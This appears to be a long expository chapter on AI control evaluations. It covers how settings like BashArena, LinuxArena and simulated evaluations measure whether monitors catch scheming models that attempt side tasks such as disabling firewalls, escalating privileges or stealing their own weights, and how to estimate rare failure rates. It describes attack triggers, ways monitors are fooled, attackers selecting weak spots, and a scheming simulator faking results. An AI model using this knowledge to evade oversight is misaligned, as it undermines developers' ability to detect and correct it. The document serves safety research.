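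Programs score both kinds of task. Their scores confirmed that accidents were rare but did happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini each disabled the firewall once in 637 honest runs, by making the settings too permissive while fixing connection problems. Redwood says evaluators can rerun such cases until the accident goes away. This biases the results slightly, but Redwood considers the bias negligible for accidents that happen at most once in 1,000 runs, because it doesn't measure anything more finely than that. One in 637 is slightly above that limit, although a single accident is weak evidence of the true rate.

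BashArena also leaves more of the attack to the model. In Ctrl-Z, researchers guided the attack policies heavily, and the attacks were formulaic. In BashArena, capable models can invent attacks as they go, so the test measures their own ability better and depends less on the researchers' ideas. At the end of 2025, only the strongest models could devise attacks that evaded a monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini, and none could do so consistently.

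### Strategies that work only in the test

A substantial part of the work on BashArena went into finding "overpowered" strategies, Redwood's term for strategies that work much better in the setting than they would in a real deployment. Removing one overpowered strategy often created another.

An early version of the firewall side task used a dummy firewall, and the scoring program checked for a list of specific ways to disable it. A monitor could watch for everything on the list. Redwood fixed this by testing for effects instead, such as whether traffic gets through the firewall, so the blue team can't learn an attacker's possible methods from the scoring program.

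Redwood keeps the tests for the main tasks private and gives the model a description of the job in ordinary language, with details such as the expected file names. If the blue team had the tests, it could allow the model to run only those. This would take away much of the red team's cover, because testing is one of the few parts of a job that give a model a good reason to run fairly arbitrary code. In practice, developers will seldom have a complete set of trustworthy tests for the work they give a model.

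But descriptions are imperfect, and private tests sometimes check for things the model could only guess. A main task has 12 tests on average. If 5% of tests were impossible to pass and scattered at random, about 46% of tasks would contain at least one. If models had to pass every test, nearly half the tasks would then be impossible for any model, which would shrink the measured gap between the two models. BashArena therefore gives partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

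Partial credit gave the blue team a way to avoid danger with little loss of usefulness. Most main tasks need internet access, but only a minority of the individual tests depend on it. Cutting off the internet lowers performance from 59% to 55% and makes three of the four side tasks impossible. If the trusted model scored 35% (an invented figure), usefulness would fall only from 1 to (55 − 35) / (59 − 35), or 0.83. The blue team could also leave the connection on and tell the model to skip any feature that uses it. An honest model would then have no reason to write networking code, so any such code would look suspicious.

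Another option is to have the trusted model write the dangerous parts. This works too well in BashArena, because those parts are often simple enough for the trusted model to do properly. To rule out this option, nearly every test would have to depend on dangerous access, and the code using that access would have to be too hard for the trusted model and inseparable from the rest. BashArena comes closest to meeting these conditions with the side task about administrator rights. Redwood couldn't find any set of permissions that prevented this side task without pushing the untrusted model's performance below the trusted model's.

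### Banning what the designers can't fix

Redwood Research decided it couldn't meet this standard within BashArena's design, so it restricted the blue team instead. The blue team may not use safeguards that change the model's permissions during a run. It is also meant to avoid rules written by hand for individual side tasks, because a real developer wouldn't have a complete list of the many possible disasters.

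The ban on changing permissions is easy to enforce, but it makes BashArena useless for studying a potentially powerful kind of safeguard. The restriction on tailored rules is harder to follow, because it is harder to design a strategy as if you didn't know which four attacks to expect than to ignore an isolated fact, such as a code you have seen. Redwood suggests that the safest approach might be to design safeguards with some of the side tasks and test them on others. For BashArena, it relies on researchers to avoid tailoring, and admits that they may do it by accident.

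A study by other researchers shows how easily safeguards can be tailored to a test setting. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal states just after it has answered a question about its conduct. In SHADE-Arena, another control setting, the researchers asked whether the model had done anything the user hadn't asked for. That question caused false alarms on BashArena's long tasks, so there they asked about actions "towards a hidden side task". The more specific question suits an experiment in which someone has assigned a side task, but a real schemer might not think of its plans in those terms.

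The bans and the choice of tasks also limit what can be inferred from a BashArena safety score. Redwood left out deployments that are low-risk, easy to protect or hopeless, because better safeguards would make little difference in them. This selection helps researchers find better safeguards, but it is a poor way to learn how well control works in general, and Redwood acknowledges that it makes the work less useful for that.

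### More side tasks

BashArena has only four side tasks, so the blue team has little to defend. In December 2025, Redwood found that models could generate usable main tasks but couldn't reliably design side tasks, which were also surprisingly difficult to write by hand.

SHADE-Arena gets more variety by giving each main task its own side task. For example, a model settling the costs of a group holiday might also have to embezzle some of the money. Researchers tell the attack policy which side task applies to each run but withhold this from the safeguards. The 2025 Redwood essay calls this fundamentally unrealistic. Nobody would give a real schemer a specific goal for each job, although it might know more than its developer about opportunities for attack. Researchers who keep adjusting their safeguards against these tasks may also learn what the side tasks are and mistake this for progress.

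LinuxArena, BashArena's 2026 successor, has ten environments, each a working software system with its own main and side tasks. They include a workplace chat service, a store of machine learning models, a pipeline for processing recordings and a simulated vaccine trial. The LinuxArena documentation lists 918 main tasks and 83 side tasks, and by October Olmo and colleagues were using 92 side tasks. At least one environment has no separate copy of the software for development, so the model's changes take effect immediately in the running application.

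The larger number matters because results depend heavily on the tasks. In Olmo and colleagues' experiment, the expected success rate of attacks had a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points across pairs of main and side tasks, so four side tasks are a very small sample. But the catalogue lists only 4 to 13 side tasks for each environment, so a blue team that knew which system it was defending could still prepare for each one.

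By October 2026, models were also helping to write side tasks. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov (2026), in *Control OSWorld*, created 81 of them for models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One AI agent drafted the tasks, another checked them against the design criteria, and a person reviewed the flagged cases and any disagreements. A program checks after every action whether the side task is complete, so the researchers can count a detection as timely only if it comes before the harm, which the usual safety score doesn't require.

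Many of these harms, such as inflating one sales figure or locking a worksheet with a password, are much milder than BashArena's. When the user openly asked for the same acts, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 55 of the 81 and refused the rest. They are often harmful only because nobody asked for them. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov had to add context to some main tasks to make the harm unambiguous. In 27 of the 318 pairs, completing the side task also made the main task fail. Automation has made side tasks easier to produce, but ones that are severe, unmistakable and compatible with the main task are still hard to produce.

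### How long a setting lasts and what it can teach

Each setting suits only a certain range of models. Very capable models are more likely to find overpowered strategies or exploit gaps in the bans, and designers then have to fix the setting again or build a new one.

Partial credit can also distort usefulness scores in BashArena. Some tests check only that a program runs without errors or is fast enough, and an unfinished program may pass these more easily than a finished one. Redwood says such tests are rare. It is more concerned that safeguards that hand dangerous work to the trusted model still look better than they should, and it has no easy way to correct for this.

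Redwood expects to learn mainly qualitative lessons from control settings, such as which kinds of safeguard are promising and which quantities matter most. It expects future models to have more dangerous access and to do more of their work unchecked, and it thinks they may be able to hide scheming convincingly. A monitor's exact instructions or alarm threshold might not work under those conditions. The broad relationships between attack and defence are more likely to hold, so Redwood tries to make settings realistic only in the details likely to affect those relationships.

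While building BashArena, Redwood had trouble writing tasks in which the dangerous work couldn't be separated from the difficult work. If real jobs are also easy to divide, developers could give the dangerous parts to a trusted model and lose little usefulness. Redwood treats its experience as only weak evidence that this would work, because the trouble may have come from how it built the tasks, and attackers may be able to get around the division in ways nobody has thought of.

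## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of trials

Even with well-built test tasks, evaluators can run only a small fraction of the number of tasks that a model will do in deployment. Redwood illustrates the problem with a six-month deployment in which AI models carry out 200 million potentially dangerous tasks, each of which would take a person about two hours. The developer can have people audit 1 million of these tasks, or 0.5%, which takes about 1,000 person-years. The developer also sets aside the equivalent of 10% of the deployment's computing power and labour for the safety evaluation.

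### Frequent harms and one-off harms

Suppose the auditors check a random 0.5% of tasks and recognise every harmful act they look at. Each harmful act has a 99.5% chance of escaping them. If a scheming model commits 100 harmful acts on unrelated tasks, the chance that the auditors miss all of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it commits 1,000, the chance is 0.7%. The auditors have a 50% chance of finding at least one act if there are about 140, and a 95% chance if there are about 600.

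Random audits therefore work well against harms that take thousands of small acts. A model that sabotaged one research task in 10,000 would do so 20,000 times in this deployment, and the auditors could expect to see about 100 cases. Evaluators can estimate the damage by running the strategy for a short time and scaling up the result. A trial of 100,000 tasks would contain about ten acts of sabotage, enough for a rough estimate.

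Neither method works if the model needs to succeed only once, for example at stealing its own weights. Random audits would catch a single act 0.5% of the time, and a trial of 100,000 tasks would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the one task on which the model acted. The developer instead has to use a monitor to choose suspicious work to audit. Evaluators have to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed if the model attempts one, so the attack policy tries to attack in every run, however rarely a real schemer would.

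### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose the attack policy makes 300 attempts and never succeeds undetected. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with *n* clean trials, evaluators can look for the rate at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a success show only that the success rate is under 1%. The 95% means that if the rate were 1% or higher, at most one such evaluation in 20 would have no successes. A single success in the 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

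A success rate under 1% gives little assurance if a model can keep trying. At a rate of 1%, a model that made 100 attempts without being stopped would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is under one in a million would take 3 million trials with no successes. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

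Running ordinary tasks and counting failures doesn't close this gap, even with Redwood's evaluation budget of 20 million tasks, a tenth of the deployment. If evaluators found no failures in those tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.5 per 10 million tasks, which still allows for 30 failures in the full deployment.

A test that finds no failures also may not show whether a safety measure has worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. In a typical test of 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the retrained one failed, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had. They also mention a study of anti-scheming training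 that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

Some calculations need a single estimate rather than an upper limit, and cannot use zero. In their forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour, Williams and colleagues therefore added half a case to the counts of both failures and non-failures, so that *K* failures in *N* trials gave an estimated rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). For zero failures in 300 trials, the estimate is 0.17%. This is a reasonable guess at the rate, but a developer arguing that a model is safe should use the upper limit of 1%.

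### What the limit depends on

The 1% limit applies only to the attack policy that produced the 300 failures, not to a different strategy or a better version of the same one.

It also applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, and found that the probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They recommend using such figures for controlled comparisons between models, not to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

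Finally, the trials have to be independent, and it is easy to count the same evidence twice. LinuxArena's public sample has 932 records, 918 of which contain shell commands. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that many of these 918 repeat the same actions under a different run of the monitor, leaving 576 distinct records. Only 176 of those are attacks. An evaluator who saw no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.33% if they counted 918 trials, and at 1.7% if they counted the 176 attacks.

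A subtler problem is that repeated runs of one task tend to turn out the same way. Olmo and colleagues measured how much attack success varied between pairs of main and side tasks. Their results imply that about two-thirds of the variance in outcomes came from the choice of pair and a third from chance differences between runs. At that ratio, 300 runs spread over 10 pairs estimate the average about as precisely as 15 runs on 15 different pairs, so additional runs are usually more useful on new tasks than on repeats.

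Olmo and colleagues ran each pair twice to separate these two sources of error. They also measured a third, the systematic difference between their simulated runs and real ones, which extra runs would not remove.

### Creating rare situations on purpose

A red team's strategy may depend on a rare opportunity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the red team plans to attack only on tasks involving the system that launches new training runs, which make up one task in 2 million. A deployment of 200 million tasks would contain about 100 of them. To see 400 by drawing tasks at random, evaluators would have to run about 800 million tasks, four times the whole deployment.

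Redwood's solution is importance sampling, which means testing rare but important cases far more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The evaluators find or write 400 tasks of the right kind, run the attack policy on them, and use the formula

P(harm on a random task) = P(opening) × P(undetected success, given an opening)

The evaluators can estimate the first factor by counting such tasks in past records, without running any attacks. The red team can also supply a classifier, a program that picks out the tasks worth attacking. The evaluators then use the attack policy on those tasks and the ordinary model on the rest. This saves a lot of work when there are many strategies to test.

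To choose the tasks, evaluators need to know the red team's plan. Redwood gives the example of an attack policy that misbehaves only when the input contains the number 30948. Nobody could collect enough of these inputs without knowing about the number. The test is still fair, because the evaluators use this knowledge only to decide which inputs to run. They don't tell the blue team or the monitor that the number matters, so the safeguards gain no advantage they wouldn't have in deployment.

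The evaluators do have to stop the unusual mix of tasks from influencing the safeguards. If they set the alarm threshold using a batch in which every task contained 30948, or let a monitor learn from that batch during the evaluation, the safeguards would adapt to a mix of tasks that would almost never occur in real use.

Importance sampling can also make a model's own rare outputs appear more often in the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

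Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and corrected each result for how much likelier it had become:

estimated rate = average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while ordinary sampling with that many answers would usually have found no failures.

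The correction works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting was the more accurate of their two methods on short code, where failures took a single form. On longer functions, which could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure.

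### Splitting a long attack into steps

Suppose the attack on the training system has three steps, and the attack policy gets through them undetected 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluators ran it 400 times from start to finish, they would have a 67% chance of seeing no successes.

If they instead tested each step separately, 400 times each, they would expect 80, 40 and 20 successes. Multiplying the three measured rates gives an estimate of 0.1%, with a standard error of about 28% of that figure. To get the same precision by counting complete attacks, they would need about 12,500 attempts instead of 1,200 shorter runs.

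Some recent methods apply the same principle when there are no obvious steps. They score how close each output comes to failure and raise the threshold in stages, estimating at each stage the chance of reaching the next. If each of five stages has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the overall probability is 1 in 100,000. Eshra and colleagues used this approach to estimate the probability of severe behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu applied a version to the internal activations of very small models to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

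Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depended on how heavily they penalised each kind of error. Their own method did well when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a rival method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For a developer worried about catastrophe, penalising underestimates more heavily seems more appropriate.

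Splitting a failure into steps doesn't help if nobody can reproduce those steps. In its essay on sketching a control safety case, Redwood Research says test tasks might be useless because models could carry out strategies over periods too long to simulate.

### From measured rates to a whole deployment

The evaluators now have a success rate of 0.1% per attempt and about 100 opportunities in the deployment. Multiplying them suggests a risk of about 10%, but that ignores the chance that the developer catches the model before an attack succeeds. Redwood recommends putting the measured rates into a mathematical model of the deployment. The inputs to a simple version might be the attacker's success rate, the share of tasks that people audit, how often the auditors miss an attack, how often the model attacks, and the number of tasks.

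The reasoning behind the safety score extends to a limited number of opportunities, *N*. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds undetected and *d* the chance that it ends in detection, then

P(success before detection) = [*s*/(*d* + *s*)] × [1 − (1 − *d* − *s*)ᴺ]

With *s* = 0.1%, *d* = 30% and *N* = 100, the risk is 0.33%. It would be almost the same with 1,000 opportunities, because the developer would probably catch the model within the first few attempts. If the safeguards detected only 1% of attempts, the risk would be 6.1% with 100 opportunities and 9.1% with 1,000. An evaluator who has measured a high detection rate therefore doesn't need to know exactly how often opportunities arise.

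Like the safety score, the formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same odds. If one disguise works every time, the first success makes later ones much more likely, and the measured average is misleading. Running more trials makes the estimates of *s* and *d* more precise but doesn't test whether the formula describes the deployment.

### Extrapolating beyond the test

Another approach is to extrapolate from how failures become more common. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measured the probability that each of several hundred test prompts would produce a given bad behaviour. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale and used it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within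 a factor of ten of the true figure.

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. They reverse the effect of safety training until failures are frequent, measure the failure rate and how quickly it is changing at that point, and use that trend to estimate the trained model's failure rate. They checked 41 estimates against direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three. With about 1,000 labelled runs and a preliminary scan that needs no labels, the method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

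Both methods assume that rare failures continue a trend visible in more common ones. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A schemer that attacks only when it sees 30948 would break both assumptions, since its behaviour on other inputs would show no trend towards an attack. In a control evaluation, the red team chooses the trigger, so the evaluators can test it directly. Extrapolation may be more useful for unplanned failures, such as a monitor's occasional errors.

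### False alarms and small audit budgets

Setting the alarm threshold takes many honest runs as well. A model in BashArena takes about 50 steps to finish a main task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.08% of honest steps, the share of honest runs with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0008)⁵⁰ ≈ 3.9%

At an audit budget of about 4%, a monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini reached a safety score of 74%. Redwood Research thinks a real developer probably couldn't audit that much work, and that 1% or even 0.1% would be more plausible. It reported results at 4% because much smaller budgets are hard to evaluate with confidence without far more samples.

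The reason is that the threshold depends on the few honest runs that look most suspicious. An evaluator with one honest run of each of BashArena's 637 main tasks would have these numbers to work with:

| Audit budget | False alarms allowed per step | Honest runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.08% | 25 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | Fewer than 1 |

At a 0.1% budget, the evaluator would have to set the threshold above the most suspicious honest run, with no data on how far above. Getting 25 runs above the threshold again would take about 25,000 honest runs. The 0.5% budget in Redwood's illustrative deployment is already low enough to make the threshold hard to set.

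The problem is worse for an alarm that would make the company stop using the model. To expect fewer than one false shutdown in 200 million tasks, the developer needs a false alarm rate below 5 in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 600 million runs without a false alarm. Redwood suggests relying on an argument instead of measurement. If auditors may declare a model misaligned only when the evidence is plain enough to convince anyone, there is good reason to think false declarations will be extremely rare.

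### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Evaluators report the result for the red team's best strategy, which makes safety look worse than it is when measurements are noisy. Suppose the safeguards' true catch rate is 90% for each of ten strategies, and the evaluators test each strategy with 100 attacks. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 85% on average. With 1,000 attacks per strategy, the lowest would be about 88.5%.

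Rerunning the apparent best strategy on fresh trials and reporting only those results removes most of this error. The new estimate can be slightly too optimistic if another strategy was actually better, but also retesting the closest competitors reduces that risk.

Claims based only on trials with no successes don't have this problem. If each of ten strategies fails in all 300 of its trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that all ten have success rates under 1%. For that claim to be false, at least one strategy with a success rate of 1% or more must have failed in all 300 of its trials.

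The blue team's choices have the opposite effect. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true catch rate of 80%, and tests each on a different batch of 200 attacks. The best of the 20 results will average about 85%. If the blue team adopts that version and honestly reports its result, it will still overstate the monitor's catch rate by about 5 points.

More trials would shrink that error, but they wouldn't help if the blue team had also rewritten the monitor's instructions to describe the attacks it had already seen. The monitor would then be better at catching those attacks than new ones, and repeating them would only give a more precise estimate of how often it catches familiar attacks. The evaluators need to test it on attacks that the blue team hasn't seen. Redwood treats this test as a minimum requirement and warns that safeguards can pass it and still be overfitted.

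An experiment by Olmo and colleagues shows how that could happen. They gave a monitor descriptions of possible attack strategies, never drawn from the main task being tested, and measured how well it detected real attacks at low false alarm rates. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the monitor scored 0.841 with strategies from simulated attacks in the same environment and 0.767 with strategies from BashArena. The monitor therefore benefited from information about how attacks in that environment tend to look, an advantage that a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of attack wouldn't have.

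Evaluators can't rely on the two biases to cancel out. The pessimistic bias from picking the worst result shrinks as they run more trials, but the optimistic bias from tailoring the safeguards can grow each time the blue team studies the attacks that beat it.

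## Whether a test result holds in real deployment

A safety score can be precise and still be wrong for the real deployment. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 attacks in a test environment and the monitor catches 90% of them, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. Honest agents in this environment rarely contact outside servers, so an attack that contacts one stands out. In the company's own systems, honest agents contact outside servers all day, and the monitor would catch only 60% of such attacks at the same audit budget. Another 10,000 runs in the test environment would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 60%.

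The environment determines what harm a model can do and what evidence an attack leaves for the safeguards to detect. A company's agents work with particular codebases, services and permissions, and a control setting may contain nothing like them. Olmo and colleagues point out that developers have begun to run monitors on their agents, and typically test these monitors in purpose-built settings such as BashArena or LinuxArena. These tests provide only indirect evidence of how well the monitors will work on the company's own systems.

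*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for any inference from a safety test to deployment: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the deployment's inputs, and good results that extend beyond the specific items in the test. More trials help only with the sample size. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has similar criteria for whether a finding generalises, including test conditions close to realistic deployment and results that stay the same when the set-up varies. A score from a single control setting can't show that results stay the same across set-ups.

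*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, a small project, gives an idea of how much a monitor's performance can drop in a new setting. It tuned monitors on sabotage runs from ControlArena and then tested them on blatant cheating in SWEBench, a set of software problems. The best monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, fell from 99.3% to 93.9%. This means it put 6.1% of such pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.7%, almost nine times as many. Some of the drop probably came from tuning the monitor on the first set of runs and would have appeared on any new data.

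### Simulating the deployment's own tasks

Even when evaluators can't attack a live system or build a copy of it, they usually have records of what the developer's agents did there, including their tasks, the tools they used and the tools' outputs. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy's *Simulated Control Evaluations* uses these records to test safeguards on the deployment's own tasks without carrying out attacks.

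When the attack policy calls a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, a second language model, the simulator, writes the response that the real system would probably have given. The attack policy uses this response to choose its next action. At the end, the monitors rate the run as usual, and a judge model estimates the probability that the side task succeeded.

The simulator sees each tool call and the history of the run so far. It also has two sources of information about the real system:

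- a record of an honest agent doing the same main task, including all the tool responses
- read-only access to a snapshot of the system's files, including source code and configuration.

Some responses follow directly from this information, such as the contents of a file that nobody has changed. Others depend on things the simulator can't observe, so it makes up a plausible response that fits the information it has. Olmo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the simulator, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute whenever Astra refused or gave an invalid response. They also tried giving the simulator several other aids, such as a sandbox for running code, but found no evidence that these made much difference.

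A simulated attack changes nothing, so no program can check afterwards whether it worked. The researchers instead used the GPT-5.6 Sol judge that they had compared with LinuxArena's scoring programs. Unlike the monitors, the judge could read the side task's definition and scoring rules.

To check the predictions, the researchers needed a "deployment" in which they could safely carry out the attacks as well as simulate them, so they used LinuxArena. For each of the 1,000 task pairs, spread evenly over LinuxArena's ten environments, they collected two simulated attacks, two real attacks and one honest run, which the simulator used as a reference. They had developed the simulator on BashArena and a few LinuxArena pairs, and kept the other pairs for the test.

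The competing prediction came from 1,000 real attacks in BashArena, with the same attack policy and five monitors. It used real tool responses but on different tasks from the target tasks, which the other prediction covered with made-up tool responses.

### How close the predictions came

The main measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For each monitor, the researchers squared the difference between the predicted and measured safety scores. They then averaged the squares and took the square root of that average. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out. If the predictions for five monitors were off by +3, −3, +4, −4 and +3 points, the average error would be 0.6 points, but the RMSE would be 3.4.

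At a 5% audit budget, the RMSE was 3.6 percentage points for the simulated evaluations and 10.1 for BashArena. If the errors follow a bell curve, a developer who measured a safety score of 80% could expect the true score to lie between about 73% and 87% with the simulated evaluations, and between about 60% and 100% with BashArena. Part of the 3.6-point error comes from sampling. The researchers drew the prediction and "deployment" tasks separately from the same pool, so even a perfect simulation would have had a small error.

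BashArena did especially badly at predicting how suspicious attacks would look. Its estimate of the monitors' average suspicion rating was off by 2.82 points on the 0 to 10 scale, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. The simulations also reproduced the differences between monitors and the benefit of a larger audit budget, so an evaluator who relied on them would have reached much the same conclusions about which monitor to use.

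A developer also needs to know where the safeguards are weak. For this, Olmo and colleagues compared the simulations with a simple alternative, which is to assume that every part of the deployment has the average score. A control setting that happened to get the average exactly right, but contained no information about the individual parts, would give this prediction. The share of the variation that the simulations explain is

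variance explained = 1 − (typical error / spread)²

The simulations' accuracy is 1 − (typical error / spread)², where the spread is the standard deviation of the true values and the typical error is the RMSE after removing chance differences between runs and samples. A result of 0% means the simulations did no better than guessing the average every time, and 100% means they were perfect. For safety scores across categories of side task, the spread was 20.2 points and the typical error was 4.6, which gives 95%.

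| What the simulations predicted | Spread | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, by category of side task | 20.2 points | 4.6 points | 95% |
| Attack success, by task pair | 35.5 points | 19.2 points | 71% |
| Suspicion rating, by task pair | 2.03 | 0.68 | 89% |
| Suspicion rating, by environment | 0.63 | 0.25 | 85% |

The simulations explained 78% of the variance in safety scores across the ten environments. Because this measure uses squared errors, the typical error was still 47% of the spread in scores. The simulations also explained 71% of the variance in attack success between task pairs, but their prediction for any one pair was typically off by 19 points. The simulations are much better at finding the weak parts of a deployment than at assessing a single job.

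The researchers needed to simulate fewer than 50 pairs, 4.6% as many as the deployment contained, to predict safety more accurately than BashArena did, with an error below 10.1 points.

Olmo and colleagues also checked whether the simulated attacks resembled the real ones. They had a language model describe each attack's strategy, sorted the descriptions into groups, and compared how often each group occurred. They did the same for the attack policy's reasoning and for the monitor's. To measure the difference between two sets of frequencies, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

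*D* = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the frequency of a kind of behaviour in real runs, *q* is its predicted frequency, and the sum covers all kinds of behaviour. If two strategies each account for half of the real attacks, a prediction of half and half has a divergence of 0, while a prediction of 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.74 bits. The divergence increases most when a prediction gives little weight to something that really happens, which is the more dangerous mistake when designing safeguards.

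For all three kinds of description, the simulations' divergence was less than a tenth of BashArena's and about as small as the divergence between two sets of real runs on the same tasks. The monitor that did better with simulated strategies than with BashArena's scored only 0.01 lower with the simulated ones than with strategies from real attacks in the same environment, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

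### Averages and chosen opportunities

The average rate of attack success was 25.4% in the simulations and 25.5% in the real runs. This match is less impressive than the other results because it may come from two errors cancelling out. The judge overestimated success on real attacks by 3.7 points. If it did the same on simulated attacks, only about 21.7% of them would have succeeded under the usual scoring rules, which would mean that the simulator made attacks slightly too hard and the judge's error offset this. This is uncertain because the judge may behave differently on simulated records. Even if the errors do cancel in LinuxArena, they could add up in other settings.

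Errors on different tasks can also cancel out in the average. Olmo and colleagues ranked the 92 side tasks by how badly the simulations mispredicted attack success, and the worst five accounted for about half of the total squared error. This implies that the typical error on those five was about four times as large as on the other 87. These large errors barely affect the average because they are few and don't all go in the same direction.

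A simulated evaluation can be nearly right on average and still greatly overestimate safety against a scheming model that chooses where to attack. Suppose the evaluation predicts a safety score of 80% for each of ten kinds of work. It is exactly right about nine of them, but the true score for the tenth is 55%. The average prediction is only 2.5 points too high, but if the model attacks only in the tenth kind of work, the true score is 25 points lower than the developer thinks. Control evaluations conservatively assume that the model knows enough to do this. Olmo and colleagues also cite evidence that safety falls meaningfully when attackers select their opportunities.

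Simulation helps with this problem because it can show the developer which categories of side task are weak. If scores vary between categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of 80% could include several categories at 60% or lower. A single average from another control setting would not show them. The remaining risk is that the model finds one of the simulator's few large errors. Nobody would know where those errors were in a real deployment, because the researchers could identify the five worst side tasks only by carrying out the attacks.

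Results for individual strategies are even less reliable. The researchers sorted the attacks into 49 groups and compared how often each group succeeded undetected. One group succeeded undetected in 35% of real runs but no simulated ones, and another in 52% of simulated runs but no real ones. These groups contained only 7 to 11 runs of each kind, so chance may explain part of the gap. Even so, the simulations were far more informative about strategies than BashArena, which predicted the same 30% rate for most groups, when the real rates ranged from 0% to 57%.

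Simulation was better at revealing that a strategy could work than at measuring how often it would. In a fresh set of real attacks, about 90% of the undetected successes used kinds of strategy that had succeeded undetected at least once in simulation. For BashArena, the figure was about 8%. But the fresh attacks were on the same tasks, so the 90% doesn't show that simulation would reveal strategies for new kinds of work.

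### What the study leaves untested

LinuxArena stood in for real deployment throughout, but its environments are themselves part of a control setting. Olmo and colleagues tried to get closer to real use by having the simulator continue sessions in which Redwood staff had used AI agents for research and engineering. A language model shown both versions picked the simulated one as real 41% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The agents' behaviour in the simulated continuations was also closer to the real sessions than behaviour in LinuxArena was. But none of these sessions contained an attack, so the check provides no evidence about attack success or safety scores.

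A company that used the method would also lack some things that made it work in LinuxArena. There, the judge could read a precise definition of each side task and its scoring rules, which the company would have to write. The company would also have few or no real attacks to measure the judge's bias with. And because the simulator relies on an honest record of the same main task, the method is least suited to new kinds of work, where the company has the least experience of what might go wrong.

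The simulator can also make errors that look realistic. The self-critique step that Olmo and colleagues added made simulated runs more convincing but less accurate, apparently because it introduced plausible but unrealistic network problems with outside services. An attack that fails in simulation because a made-up connection timed out might succeed on the real system, and a reader who checked only whether the record looked natural would miss the error.

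All of this assumes that the simulator is trying to be accurate. If the simulator were a schemer, it could make successful attacks look like failures and so raise the safety score. Olmo and colleagues don't currently know how to get reliable results from a simulator they can't trust. The simplest solution is to use a weaker, trusted model as the simulator, but they got their results with GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than the model playing the attacker. It is still unclear how much accuracy would be lost by using a trusted simulator, and that loss may determine whether the method is usable for the most capable models.

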